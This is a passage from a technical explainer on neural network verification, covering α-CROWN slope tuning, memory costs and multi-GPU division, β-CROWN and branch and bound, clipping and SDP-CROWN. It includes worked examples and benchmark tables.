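| LinearizeNN, controllers | 43.44 / 48.35 | 2.96 / 6.59 | 4.95 / 11.92 |
| MalBeWare, malware | 5.42 / 5.42 | 4.26 / 5.30 | 2.80 / 7.70 |
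| Metaroom | 12.78 / 13.17 | 1.68 / 5.30 | 3.11 / 9.07 |
| SafeNLP, sentences | 18.82 / 18.82 | 0.47 / 5.10 | 2.27 / 8.38 |
| SAT ReLU, verifier tests | 58.99 / 58.99 | 0.51 / 5.13 | 2.67 / 8.92 |
| TLL, lattice networks | 293.12 / 303.24 | 18.63 / 45.03 | 14.45 / 21.22 |

On the GPU, Luna's ranges were narrower on six sets, equal on four, and about 0.05% wider on one, CORA. Of those six, the improvement was about 10% on LinearizeNN and between 0.5% and 3.3% on the other five.

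The average widths from the CPU tests cover only the instances that both programs finished, which can change the averages a lot. On Metaroom, both programs had an average width of 0.16 on CPUs, compared with about 13 on the GPU. The five instances that auto_LiRPA did not finish on CPUs apparently had far wider ranges than the other 95, and they account for nearly all the difference.

Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 instances on CPUs, and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. All 30 of Luna's timeouts were on CIFAR-100. auto_LiRPA timed out on 100 CIFAR-100 instances, including every one with the larger of the two network types, and on 12 TLL and 5 Metaroom instances. An instance counts as finished if the program returned its bounds in time, even if the verdict was "unknown".

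Luna was faster on every set in both rounds, but much of its lead on small networks comes from shorter startup time rather than from α-CROWN. On two tiny networks where the analysis took almost no time, LeCates and Wu measured about 0.5 seconds for Luna and 4.8 seconds for auto_LiRPA, which has to start Python and load its libraries. On SafeNLP and SAT ReLU, startup time explains nearly all of the difference on CPUs.

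After subtracting the startup times from the other CPU averages, auto_LiRPA is faster than Luna on five sets. On MalBeWare, for example, about 3.7 seconds remain for Luna and 0.5 for auto_LiRPA. The correction is rough, since startup times may vary with the network and the machine. Luna was still two to three times as fast on CIFAR-100 and TLL, where the analysis itself takes longest.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of joint tuning. If auto_LiRPA kept its intermediate bounds fixed, which is its documented default, the equal widths on four sets would mean that joint tuning added almost nothing there. But the programs also differ in how they store slopes and traverse the network, and only Luna has the clamp.

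LeCates and Wu did not test Luna with any of these features switched off, nor auto_LiRPA with its intermediate bounds free to change. Their results therefore don't show how much the clamp contributes, or whether the ascent would often loosen intermediate bounds without it.

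## How the number of slopes and the memory grow

α-CROWN can tune each bound separately if every hidden neuron has its own slopes for its lower and upper bounds, but the number of slopes then grows with the square of the network's width. A modest image classifier can need millions of slopes for one image, and branch and bound needs a new set for every sub-domain. Graphics processors have limited memory, so verifiers leave out, share or freeze most of these slopes.

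### Counting the slopes

Let the ReLU layers have d₁, d₂, …, dₘ neurons. If all backward passes share one slope per neuron, there are d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ slopes.

Now give every target its own. The backward pass for a neuron in layer i goes through layers 1 to i − 1, so it needs up to d₁ + … + dᵢ₋₁ slopes for the lower bound and as many again for the upper bound. Layer i has dᵢ such neurons. A row of the output specification needs only a lower bound, but its pass goes through all m layers. With R rows and S sub-domains, the total is

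S · [ 2 · Σ dₖdᵢ + R · Σ dₖ ],

where the first sum runs over all pairs of an earlier layer k and a later layer i, and the second over all layers. If every layer has d neurons, the first part comes to m(m − 1)d² slopes per sub-domain, so doubling the width quadruples it. Wang and colleagues give the same growth rate, O(L²d²) for a network with L layers.

Xu and colleagues tested a small photo classifier called Base, whose ReLU layers have 2,048, 1,024 and 100 neurons. With one shared slope per neuron, it has 3,172 slopes. With separate slopes, the count is:

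| Targets | Neurons in earlier layers | Slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 neurons in layer 2, both bounds | 2,048 | 4,194,304 |
| 100 neurons in layer 3, both bounds | 3,072 | 614,400 |
| 1 output row, lower bound only | 3,172 | 3,172 |
| Total | | 4,811,876 |

The neurons of the first layer are missing from the list of targets because the closed formula already gives their exact ranges.

Stored as 32-bit numbers, these slopes take 19.2 MB for one photo. But Xu and colleagues bounded 400 sub-domains of Base at a time, and 400 full sets of slopes would take 7.7 GB. The 7.7 GB figure is a worst case calculated from the layer widths, assuming that every neuron is unstable and that the verifier tunes every bound in every sub-domain. With the shared slopes that Xu and colleagues used, the same batch needs only 5.1 MB.

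The Wide network has the same structure as Base but twice as many neurons in each convolutional layer. Its worst-case count is 18.0 million, 3.7 times that of Base.

### What else has to fit in memory

The ascent stores each slope and its gradient. The Adam optimizer, which Wang and colleagues used, also keeps two running averages per slope, one of past gradients and one of their squares. The auto_LiRPA option `keep_best`, on by default, saves another copy of the slopes from the best step so far. Storing all five numbers per slope would raise the memory for Base from 7.7 GB to 38.5 GB, more than the 24 GB on Wang and colleagues' graphics card.

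The third use of memory is storing the coefficients that the backward passes accumulate. The software can discard one layer's coefficients after computing the next layer's if the slopes are fixed, but it has to keep them if the slopes are tuned, because the gradient for a neuron's slope contains the coefficient on that neuron.

Each target has its own coefficient on every earlier neuron, so there are as many of these coefficients as there are fully separate slopes. Each target also has a coefficient on each of the photo's 3,072 input values. For Base, this makes 11.7 million coefficients per sub-domain, which take about 47 MB if the software stores them all.

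Whether the slopes or the coefficients take more memory depends on how the verifier handles the hidden neurons. With fully separate slopes on Base, the slopes and the four values stored with each one total 24 million numbers, about twice as many as the coefficients. When targets share slopes, the coefficients take more memory, because each target still has its own. If the verifier keeps the intermediate bounds fixed and bounds only one output row, it needs 3,172 slopes and 6,244 coefficients per sub-domain. The slopes, their gradients and the optimizer's averages then take more memory than the coefficients.

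The network's weights also take memory, but all targets and sub-domains share one copy. A convolutional network has few weights because each filter applies the same ones at many positions. The second convolution in Base connects 2,048 neurons to 1,024 others with only 2,048 weights. The whole network has about 106,000 weights, while 400 sub-domains have 1.27 million slopes, even with only one slope per neuron in each.

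In a wide fully connected network, there are h² weights between two layers of width h, but with fixed intermediate bounds each output row needs only h slopes per layer in each sub-domain. The slopes therefore outnumber the weights only when the number of sub-domains times the number of rows exceeds about h. This takes a few hundred sub-domains at width 256 and thousands at width 8,192. When the verifier bounds a whole hidden layer, the coefficients form a matrix as large as the weight matrix, so weights and coefficients take most of the memory unless the batch is very large.

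### Savings that keep the bounds as tight

A stable neuron needs no slope, because its ReLU is already linear. It also doesn't need tight bounds, since no relaxation uses its l and u. A verifier can therefore leave out both the slopes at stable neurons and the slopes used to tighten stable neurons' bounds.

The two savings multiply, so if a fifth of the neurons in every layer of Base were unstable, the number of slopes for hidden targets would fall to one twenty-fifth. The total would be about 193,000 slopes per sub-domain, or 0.31 GB for 400 sub-domains. If the verifier keeps its earlier bounds, splitting never makes a stable neuron unstable, so the list of unstable neurons from the undivided problem also works for every sub-domain.

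LeCates and Wu built both savings into Luna, which also skips the backward pass for a layer that has no unstable neurons. Luna finds stable neurons with interval bounds, so it probably saves less in the later layers of a deep network.

Convolutional layers allow a further reduction in memory. A neuron in the second layer of Base depends on a patch of 4 by 4 positions in each of eight channels, which is 128 of the 2,048 neurons before it. Its coefficients on the other 1,920 are zero, so storing only the patch cuts this coefficient matrix to a sixteenth of its size without changing any bound. The reduction shrinks as the backward pass moves toward the input, because the patches widen. At the input, the same neuron depends on 10 by 10 pixels. Neurons in a fully connected layer usually depend on everything before them, so storing only the patch does not reduce memory there.

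α,β-CROWN can store convolution coefficients in this compact form. MathWorks documents the choice as `GeneralConvMode` in its MATLAB interface. The default, `"patches"`, is efficient but may not support every architecture, while `"matrix"` is slower and supports more. LeCates and Wu describe a different default for both Luna and auto_LiRPA, which start with full matrices and switch to patches when a heuristic favours them.

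A slope outside the patch does not affect the bound, so a verifier can also leave it out. On Base, this reduces the worst case from 4,811,876 slopes to 879,716, most of which belong to the 100 neurons of the fully connected layer.

### Savings that loosen the bounds

The remaining methods reduce the number of slopes much further, but their bounds are somewhat looser. Wang and colleagues let all targets in a hidden layer share one set of slopes, which reduces the growth from O(L²d²) to O(L²d). Xu and colleagues had used one set for all hidden neurons and the output, so the number of slopes grows only as O(Ld).

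For Base, with every neuron unstable, the choices compare as follows:

| How the verifier assigns slopes | Slopes per sub-domain | Memory for 400 sub-domains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for every target and direction | 4,811,876 | 7.7 GB |
| The same, without slopes outside the patches | 879,716 | 1.4 GB |
| One set per hidden layer of targets and direction, one for the output | 13,412 | 21 MB |
| One set for all bounds | 3,172 | 5.1 MB |
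| Intermediate bounds frozen, one output row | 3,172 | 5.1 MB |

These figures cover the slopes alone, without gradients, optimizer state or coefficients.

Sharing slopes within a layer saves nearly as much memory as sharing all of them, and still lets the passes for different layers use different slopes. The extra 10,240 slopes add only 16 MB to the batch. Wang and colleagues say that using more slopes than Xu and colleagues did gave them tighter bounds and better overall performance. When they imitated the older algorithm in their own program, it also outperformed the original. They credit this partly to a generally better implementation, so the benefit of the additional slopes alone is unknown.

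Users can turn on sharing with `use_shared_alpha` in auto_LiRPA and with `share_alphas` in α,β-CROWN, which MathWorks lists as `SolverAlphaCrownShareAlphas` in MATLAB.

For a convolutional layer, a verifier could also use one set of slopes per channel. The second layer of Base has 16 channels with 64 neurons each, so it would need 16 sets per direction instead of 1,024. This should loosen the bounds less than sharing one set across the whole layer. Two neurons in the same channel can share a set without any loss if their patches do not overlap, because no slope affects both of their bounds. In Base, a first-layer slope affects at most four neurons in any one channel of the second layer, but up to 64 across all channels. With one set per channel, each slope is therefore a compromise between the bounds of at most four neurons. Further back in a deeper network, the patches overlap more, so the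 advantage shrinks.

Sharing slopes does little to reduce the memory for coefficients. If the verifier still tunes the intermediate bounds in every sub-domain, Base needs 47 MB of coefficients per sub-domain, or almost 19 GB for 400 sub-domains. Compact storage reduces this, but freezing the intermediate bounds removes most of it, because the verifier then has to differentiate only the output's backward pass.

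Wang and colleagues froze most intermediate bounds after the first run to save computing time. Freezing also saves memory, because the verifier can discard the slopes behind those bounds before branching starts. However, it can then no longer tighten a hidden neuron's frozen bounds for the conditions of a sub-domain. auto_LiRPA goes further by default and never tunes the intermediate bounds.

However, freezing does not reduce the number of output rows. A classifier with 100 classes has up to 99 rows, one for each rival class to rule out. If each row has its own slopes, the verifier needs up to 99 slopes per neuron in every sub-domain.

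A smaller batch also saves memory without changing the bounds, but it is slower because the graphics processor (GPU) handles fewer sub-domains at once. Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 on Base and 200 on Wide, and they limited the number of unproved sub-domains to 12,000 because of GPU memory. Wang and colleagues' batches ranged from 4,096 sub-domains on a small convolutional network to 8 on a residual network, which has connections that skip layers. Network size alone doesn't explain their choices, since on two nearly identical networks called ConvBig they used 1,024 sub-domains for handwritten digits and 10 for colour photos.

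### Measured memory

Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the peak memory of auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN on 48 GB GPUs. They compared one GPU with two that split the weights between them. In the last row of the table, the two GPUs also split the coefficients.

| Network | Method | Peak on one GPU | Peak per GPU with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network 256×6, batch of 512 | Branch and bound | 212 MB | 216 MB |
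| Digit network 256×6, batch of 4,096 | Branch and bound | 1,537 MB | 1,541 MB |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-medium, batch of 64 | Branch and bound | 960 MB | 930 MB |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-large | α-CROWN, no splits needed | 4,611 MB | 4,642 MB |
| 4 layers of width 8,192 | CROWN | 14,759 MB | 9,782 MB |
| 8 layers of width 4,096 | CROWN | 16,726 MB | 10,232 MB |
| 1 hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, batch of 2,048 | CROWN | 26,826 MB | 13,513 MB |

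The digit network has only about 1.5 MB of weights. When the batch grows from 512 to 4,096 sub-domains, peak memory rises by 1.3 GB. This is about 0.37 MB per additional sub-domain, enough for fewer than 100,000 32-bit numbers. Six layers of 256 neurons with fully separate slopes would need almost two million numbers per sub-domain, so the verifier cannot have been tuning every hidden neuron's bounds separately in each one.

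Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute about 1.5 GB of the larger run's memory to slopes, but this is almost the entire peak, so the figure probably includes some or all of the gradients, optimizer state and coefficients. The measurements show that memory grows with the batch and that the weights add little to it, but they don't separate the slopes from everything else that grows with the batch.

The same caution applies to ResNet-large, for which they report more than 4 GB of slopes and about 95 MB of weights. LeCates and Wu count at most 3.8 million parameters in this benchmark's networks, which would take about 15 MB. With either figure, the weights are a small part of the total. The gap is even larger for a small transformer, a type of network common in language models, which has 0.3 MB of weights but reached a memory peak of about 1 GB after 78 sub-domains.

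Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran CROWN with fixed slopes on the wide fully connected networks, so they had no tuned slopes to store. They found that weights and coefficients dominate memory use on these networks, which fits the count above but doesn't show how α-CROWN would use memory on them.

The largest network in their tests has 262,144 hidden neurons, 4,096 inputs and more than a billion weights, which take about 4 GB. It has only one hidden layer, though, so its pre-activation bounds need no backward passes. In LeCates and Wu's GPU tests, Luna and auto_LiRPA ran α-CROWN on networks with up to 67 million parameters. The GPU had 80 GB of memory, but LeCates and Wu don't report how much the programs used.

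### Dividing the work among several GPUs

Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques for training large models. With fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU permanently stores only its share of every weight matrix. Just before a layer's step in the backward pass, the GPUs exchange their shares so that each has the full matrix, which they discard right after the step. The arithmetic is unchanged, and in all eight of their tests the bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU.

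On the wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%. Memory use before the first bound computation fell by 80 to 90%, although dividing the weights between two GPUs can save at most half. Four matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 weights take about 1.1 GB, but the single-GPU program held 8.8 GB before it computed any bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the difference partly to additional buffers that auto_LiRPA allocates while it sets up the network. Their formula, which leaves out such buffers, predicts a peak saving of only about 12 to 20% for four layers. A single-GPU program that used memory more efficiently might therefore achieve part of the measured saving.

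Dividing the weights barely helped branch and bound. It added about 4 MB per GPU on the digit network and saved 30 MB on ResNet-medium. Two GPUs appeared to have a 27-fold advantage in an early comparison because the two versions were processing different numbers of sub-domains. The advantage disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added a setting that gives both versions the same work.

Their other technique, tensor parallelism, also divides the coefficients and the computation. It nearly halved peak memory on the network with 262,144 hidden neurons. But in deeper networks, matching the single-GPU result exactly would require communication at every step of the passes for the hidden neurons. To avoid this, they used interval bounds for neurons inside the divided blocks. On the 256×2, 256×4 and 256×6 digit networks, the lower bounds differed from the single-GPU ones by up to 0.00000006, 5.64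 and 792, respectively. The bounds remain valid, but an error of 792 makes them too loose to verify most properties.

Neither technique divides the slopes among GPUs, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin name this division as the next step. It should be fairly simple during branch and bound with frozen intermediate bounds, because a sub-domain's slopes affect only its own bound. Each of two GPUs could take half of the sub-domains, along with their slopes, optimizer state and coefficients, and keep a full copy of the weights. Joint tuning of one undivided problem is harder to distribute. Each GPU could handle some of the hidden neurons, but each layer's bounds depend on the bounds of earlier layers, so the GPUs would have to exchange bounds and gradients at every step of the ascent.

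## What the best slopes leave loose and what branch and bound adds

A certified bound can fall short of the true minimum for two reasons. Gradient ascent may not have found the best slopes, in which case more steps or a better starting point would help. The relaxation may also be loose at every choice of slopes, so even the best ones leave a gap. To remove that gap, a verifier has to split the problem or use a relaxation that keeps more information about how the neurons depend on each other.

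### Two copies of one neuron

Xu and colleagues describe a tiny network in which both kinds of error appear. Two separate neurons receive the same input x, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the output is their difference:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

This is 0 for every x. The backward pass, however, puts the lower line αx in place of one neuron and the upper line x/2 + 1/2 in place of the other, which gives

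f(x) ≥ (α − 1/2)x − 1/2.

The minimum of the right-hand side is −1/2 − |α − 1/2|. CROWN's slope of 1 gives a bound of −1. Gradient ascent lowers the slope to 1/2 and raises the bound to −1/2, the best any slope can achieve. Half of CROWN's error therefore came from a poor slope and the other half from the relaxation itself.

The linear program with triangles also gives −1/2, since the best slopes match it. At x = 0, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1/2, and the solver gives the first neuron 0 and the second 1/2. Each value is allowed for a neuron considered alone, but the program does not require two neurons with equal inputs to have equal outputs. Joint tuning does not help either, because both neurons are in the first hidden layer and their pre-activation bounds are already exact.

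A program could look for duplicate neurons and cancel them, but in trained networks the inputs to different neurons are usually related without being identical, and the relaxation does not capture those relations either.

### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) partly overcomes it while still treating one neuron at a time. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of the relation between a ReLU's input z and its output. But z is a weighted sum, and its individual terms carry information that z alone does not.

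Take f(x) = x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true minimum is −1. Since z = x₁ + x₂ ranges from −2 to 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, and

f(x) ≥ x₂ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 = (x₂ − x₁)/2 − 1.

The minimum is −2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. At that corner z is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 1. There is no lower slope to tune, because the ReLU has a negative coefficient.

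A bound written in terms of x₁ and x₂ is tighter here. Since x₁ is at most 1, the sum x₁ + x₂ is at most x₂ + 1, and x₂ + 1 is never negative, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ x₂ + 1. Substituting this gives f(x) ≥ −1, which is exact.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that inequalities of this kind, together with the two lower sides of the triangle, give the tightest convex relaxation of a neuron and its weighted sum when the neuron's inputs range over a box. The number of these inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but an algorithm can find the one that a given point violates most in linear time. In their experiments, a fast propagation method that picks its upper bounds this way verified more cases than the full linear program with triangles.

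The new relaxation does not tighten the bound for the two-copy network, because each neuron has a single input, and for one input the relaxation is the same as the triangle. Tightening the bound requires either constraints that involve both neurons or splitting.

### Why splitting both neurons can still fail

The two neurons in the two-copy network have pre-activations z₁ and z₂, both equal to x. Each neuron is either on or off, so splitting both gives four sub-domains.

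| Condition on z₁ | Condition on z₂ | f becomes | Inputs that meet both conditions | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₂ ≥ 0 | x − x = 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| z₁ < 0 | z₂ < 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 |
| z₁ < 0 | z₂ ≥ 0 | −x | none | −1 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 | z₂ < 0 | x | none | −1 |

No unstable neurons remain, so there is nothing left to relax or tune. But the smallest of the four bounds is −1, worse than the −1/2 that tuning gave before any split. A verifier can keep the −1/2, since a bound for the whole domain also holds on every part of it, but it cannot improve that bound.

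Both failures come from sub-domains that contain no inputs. The backward pass uses the condition z₁ < 0 to replace a ReLU with 0, but then minimizes over all x from −1 to 1, ignoring how the condition restricts x. Xu and colleagues used this example to prove that branch and bound is incomplete if it splits ReLUs and relies only on these linear bounds, meaning that it may never prove a true property even with unlimited time.

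Contradictory conditions are also fairly common. If 20 neurons all depend on the same single input and switch on at 20 different thresholds, there are more than a million combinations of states, but only 21 can occur.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 would solve the two-copy problem, because both neurons are stable on each half. Input splitting works well with a few inputs, but it is usually impractical for photos with thousands of pixels, since the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

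### Linear programs as a fallback, and β-CROWN

Xu and colleagues restored completeness by giving the contradictory cases to a linear programming solver. Once every unstable neuron has been split, the network is linear on the sub-domain, so each split condition is a linear inequality in x, and a solver can determine whether any input satisfies all of them. They proved that branch and bound is complete if linear programming detects every fully split sub-domain that contains no inputs.

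Because solvers are slow, the program calls one only when the list of unproved sub-domains reaches 12,000. The solver takes the sub-domains one at a time, using intermediate bounds computed with the tuned slopes. If it settles one, the program tries the parent next, since settling the parent removes all the sub-domains below it.

β-CROWN, by Wang and colleagues, puts the split conditions into the backward pass instead. For each split neuron it adds −βz to the linear bound if the condition is z ≥ 0, or +βz if the condition is z < 0, where β is a nonnegative number that gradient ascent tunes along with the slopes; the added term is never positive where the condition holds, so the bound stays valid there.

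In the third row of the table, f becomes −x and the condition is z₁ < 0. Adding βx with β = 1 cancels the −x and gives a bound of 0. In the fourth row, subtracting βx does the same, so β-CROWN proves the property without a solver. If the conditions contradict each other by some margin, the bound can rise without limit. For example, x − 1/2 ≥ 0 and −x − 1/2 ≥ 0 cannot both hold, and subtracting β times each left-hand side adds β to the bound. Increasing β therefore raises the bound past 0, and the verifier drops the sub-domain.

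With fixed intermediate bounds, the best α and β together give the same bound as the linear program that includes the split conditions. Wang and colleagues also proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. They note that in most real cases the verifier finishes or runs out of time long before it has split every unstable neuron, so the practical benefit is tighter bounds during the search.

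### The first experiments with tuned slopes

Xu and colleagues' 2021 measurements are now mainly of historical interest. They tested the photo classifiers Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756) on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. The program took up to 100 ascent steps on the undivided problem and up to ten per sub-domain, with a one-hour limit per property.

The main baseline was BaBSR, which bounds sub-domains with linear programs and splits the neuron with the highest estimated improvement. GNN-online also uses linear programs but chooses the split with a trained neural network. BDD+ BaBSR solves an equivalent problem layer by layer on a graphics processor. The table shows the average time in seconds, with the share of timeouts in brackets.

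| Method | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 522.5 (0%) | 1,335.4 (0%) | 2,875.2 (35.2%) | 3,325.7 (50.3%) | 2,855.2 (54.0%) |
| GNN-online | 207.4 (0%) | 638.2 (0.4%) | 1,255.4 (15.6%) | 1,642.0 (19.0%) | 1,845.7 (18.4%) |
| BDD+ BaBSR | 15.7 (0%) | 51.9 (0.4%) | 628.0 (13.4%) | 510.6 (11.4%) | 230.1 (4.4%) |
| Xu and colleagues | 11.9 (0%) | 42.0 (0%) | 633.9 (13.0%) | 375.2 (8.5%) | 81.6 (1.6%) |

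On the easy properties, the new method was faster than BaBSR because it processed branches about 200 times as fast, although it needed more of them (2,589 on average, compared with 585). Its advantage over BDD+ BaBSR, which also ran on the graphics processor, was much smaller. The new method was nearly three times as fast on Deep but marginally slower on the hard properties of Base.

An ablation that switched off parts of the method shows more about the slopes. "Batching" here means bounding hundreds of sub-domains at once. Each cell gives the average time in seconds and the speed relative to BaBSR.

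| Version | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batching, untuned slopes | 587.1 (0.89×) | 1,470.0 (0.91×) | 3,013.6 (0.95×) | 3,457.3 (0.96×) | 2,998.5 (0.95×) |
| Tuned slopes, no batching | 94.1 (5.58×) | 361.5 (3.70×) | 1,384.2 (2.07×) | 736.6 (4.51×) | 287.3 (9.94×) |
| Both | 11.9 (44.05×) | 42.0 (31.80×) | 633.9 (4.53×) | 375.2 (8.86×) | 81.6 (35.01×) |

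All these versions choose splits with BaBSR's rule, so better branching cannot explain the differences. Comparing the top and bottom rows best isolates the effect of tuning, because both versions use batching on the same hardware. Tuning made the program about 5 to 50 times as fast. Adding batching to tuned slopes made it 2 to 9 times as fast. Without tuning, the program bounded many sub-domains quickly, but the bounds were so loose that it still took longer than BaBSR.

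The time limit makes the ratios in the top row look more uniform than they should. BaBSR averaged 3,326 seconds on Wide, and no run could exceed 3,600, so the ratio there could not have fallen below 0.92 however badly the untuned version did. On the easy properties the ratio could have fallen much lower, which makes the 0.89 more informative.

In this experiment, "tuned" refers to both the slopes used to compute the intermediate bounds and those used in the output pass. The ablation therefore shows that tuning was essential to this verifier, but not how much each group contributed to the gain.

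### What splitting added to tuned slopes

In Wang and colleagues' results, when the bounds also took the split conditions into account and both methods used BaBSR's branching rule, the average time over 100 properties fell from 695 to 226 seconds on Base, from 496 to 118 on Wide and from 106 to 6 on Deep. Part of this is due to newer hardware and a better implementation, but those don't as easily explain the drop in the number of branches on Deep from 2,455 to 205.

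The same paper shows how much a verifier gains from splitting after it has tuned the slopes. The table covers the same seven networks, with the same 200 images for each, as the earlier comparison of joint tuning with linear programs. SDP-FO uses a semidefinite relaxation, which tracks products between pairs of neurons. PRIMA uses linear constraints that involve several neurons at once. The last column is the share of images for which an attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could verify a larger share.

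| Network | Joint tuning, no splits | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splits | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv, digits | 14.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 45.0% | 46.0% | 53.5% | 54.0% | 63.5% |
| CNN-A-Adv, photos | 36.0% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 42.0% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
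| CNN-A-Mix | 25.0% | 39.6% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.5% | 47.8% | 48.5% | 50.5% | 57.5% |

Better output slopes alone could not have raised the percentage of images certified with joint tuning, because the linear program with the same intermediate bounds certified no more images. Splitting raised that percentage by between 4 and 56.5 percentage points.

β-CROWN still uses one-neuron relaxations within each sub-domain. It certified more images than both methods that relate neurons directly, because its bounds are fast enough to try a very large number of splits. It took 6 to 50 seconds per image on average, whereas SDP-FO needed more than 20 hours.

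### What verifiers tune in each sub-domain

Verifiers built on α,β-CROWN still tune the output pass separately in every sub-domain. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* describes the usual arrangement, in which each split adds one β and each sub-domain starts from its parent's tuned values, so it needs only a few steps. Wang and colleagues earlier used 20 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the slopes and 0.05 for β.

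The intermediate bounds are the weak point, because most of them stay as they were before the first split. In the two-copy network, suppose the verifier splits only z₁ and leaves the other neuron's bounds at −1 and 1. For z₁ ≥ 0, β-CROWN gives

f(x) ≥ x − (x/2 + 1/2) − βx = (1/2 − β)x − 1/2,

which is −1/2 at best. The other half also gives −1/2, so the split has gained nothing, although z₁ ≥ 0 means that the second neuron is on as well.

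*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) added a way for α,β-CROWN to use such information with little computation. A split condition gives a linear inequality in the input. The output's linear bound gives another, because inputs where that bound is positive are already safe and the verifier can ignore them. "Relaxed clipping" uses these inequalities to shrink the input box. In the example, x ≥ 0 shrinks the input range to [0, 1], where both neurons are on and f = x − x = 0. The same happens on the other side, so one split proves the property.

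"Complete clipping" directly tightens the bounds of selected hidden neurons. For one vision transformer that Zhou and colleagues mention, doing this for every neuron with a general solver would require solving 152,000 linear programs per sub-domain. With a single inequality, each problem reduces to a search over one multiplier, and their program for this search was about 880 times as fast as the commercial solver Gurobi.

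On a set of control problems called lsnc, clipping reduced the number of sub-domains by up to 96%. On a cart-pole controller, verification took 1,602 seconds without clipping, 484 with relaxed clipping and 142 with complete clipping. The extra computation doesn't always save time, though. On another benchmark, complete clipping increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds.

### When the inputs form a ball

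α-CROWN also accepts a round ball as the allowed set, but its bounds are often far looser there. Suppose that four inputs satisfy x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² ≤ 1, and let

f(x) = −ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₃) − ReLU(x₄).

The true minimum is −2, where every input is 1/2. Each input by itself can be anything from −1 to 1, so each ReLU gets the upper line x/2 + 1/2, and

f(x) ≥ −(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)/2 − 2.

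The sum of the inputs is at most 2 on the ball, so the certified bound is −3. All the coefficients are negative, so the bound contains no lower slope for α-CROWN to tune.

Writing ReLU(x) as (x + |x|)/2 shows where the error comes from. The four upper lines effectively replace every |xᵢ| with 1, for a total of 4. On the ball, however, one input can reach 1 only if the others are 0, and the absolute values never add up to more than 2. Replacing 4 with 2 changes the constant to −1 and the bound to −2, which is exact.

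The error grows with the number of inputs. For n inputs the true minimum is −√n, and the linear bound is −(n + √n)/2. For a small colour photo, which has 3,072 inputs, these are about −55 and −1,564.

Splitting tightens the bound slowly in this example. With four inputs, splitting the neurons one at a time and following the branch where each is active raises the bound from −3 to −2.82, −2.58, −2.30 and finally −2. The bound on that branch is exact only after the verifier has split all four neurons.

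### Geometric and functional loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* separates two sources of looseness within a layer. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of jointly reachable pre-activations with a larger, simpler set. Functional loss comes from using a linear bound that is not the best possible one over that simpler set.

α-CROWN uses a box as the simpler set, with one interval per neuron. Over a box it has no functional loss, because some choice of slopes always gives the exact minimum of a weighted sum of the layer's ReLUs. In the four-input example, the linear bound over the full box is −4, which is also the true minimum there. The entire error on the ball is geometric.

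The two-copy network also has geometric loss. Its pre-activations always satisfy z₁ = z₂, so they lie on the diagonal of a square, but α-CROWN builds its lines for the whole square. The backward pass restores part of this connection by writing both pre-activations in terms of x, so the bound is −1/2 rather than −1, the minimum over the square.

### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the geometric loss for balls. Semidefinite programs already handled balls well, but the standard methods work with an n × n matrix for a layer of n neurons and become impractical beyond about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN uses semidefinite programming theory only to get a better constant term, and it adds one tunable number λ per layer.

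SDP-CROWN keeps the coefficients that α-CROWN's lines produce but changes the constant. For one layer of ReLUs and a ball of radius ρ around zero, α-CROWN's constant is −ρ times the sum of the absolute values of the negative coefficients. SDP-CROWN's constant, at the best λ, is −ρ times their Euclidean length. In the four-input example, all coefficients are −1/2, so the constant improves from −2 to −1. The improvement is at most a factor of √n. Chiu and colleagues proved that in this setting no larger constant is valid with those coefficients.

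The number λ works much like a slope. In the example, the constant is −(λ + 1/λ)/2, which is valid for every positive λ and best at λ = 1. The same ascent can therefore tune λ together with α, and the bound is still sound if the ascent stops early.

In deeper layers, SDP-CROWN has to enclose the image of the ball in a new ball or in an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. This works well if the network has a small Lipschitz constant, so that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to have this property.

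The SDP-CROWN paper also reports results for LP-ALL, whose bounds no choice of slopes can beat. On a small convolutional digit classifier, LP-ALL certified 10% of 200 images, α-CROWN certified none, and SDP-CROWN certified 81.5%. On a photo classifier called CNN-C, LP-ALL and α-CROWN both certified 24.5%, and SDP-CROWN certified 42.5%. Better slopes would therefore have added at most 10 percentage points to α-CROWN's result on the digit classifier and nothing on CNN-C.

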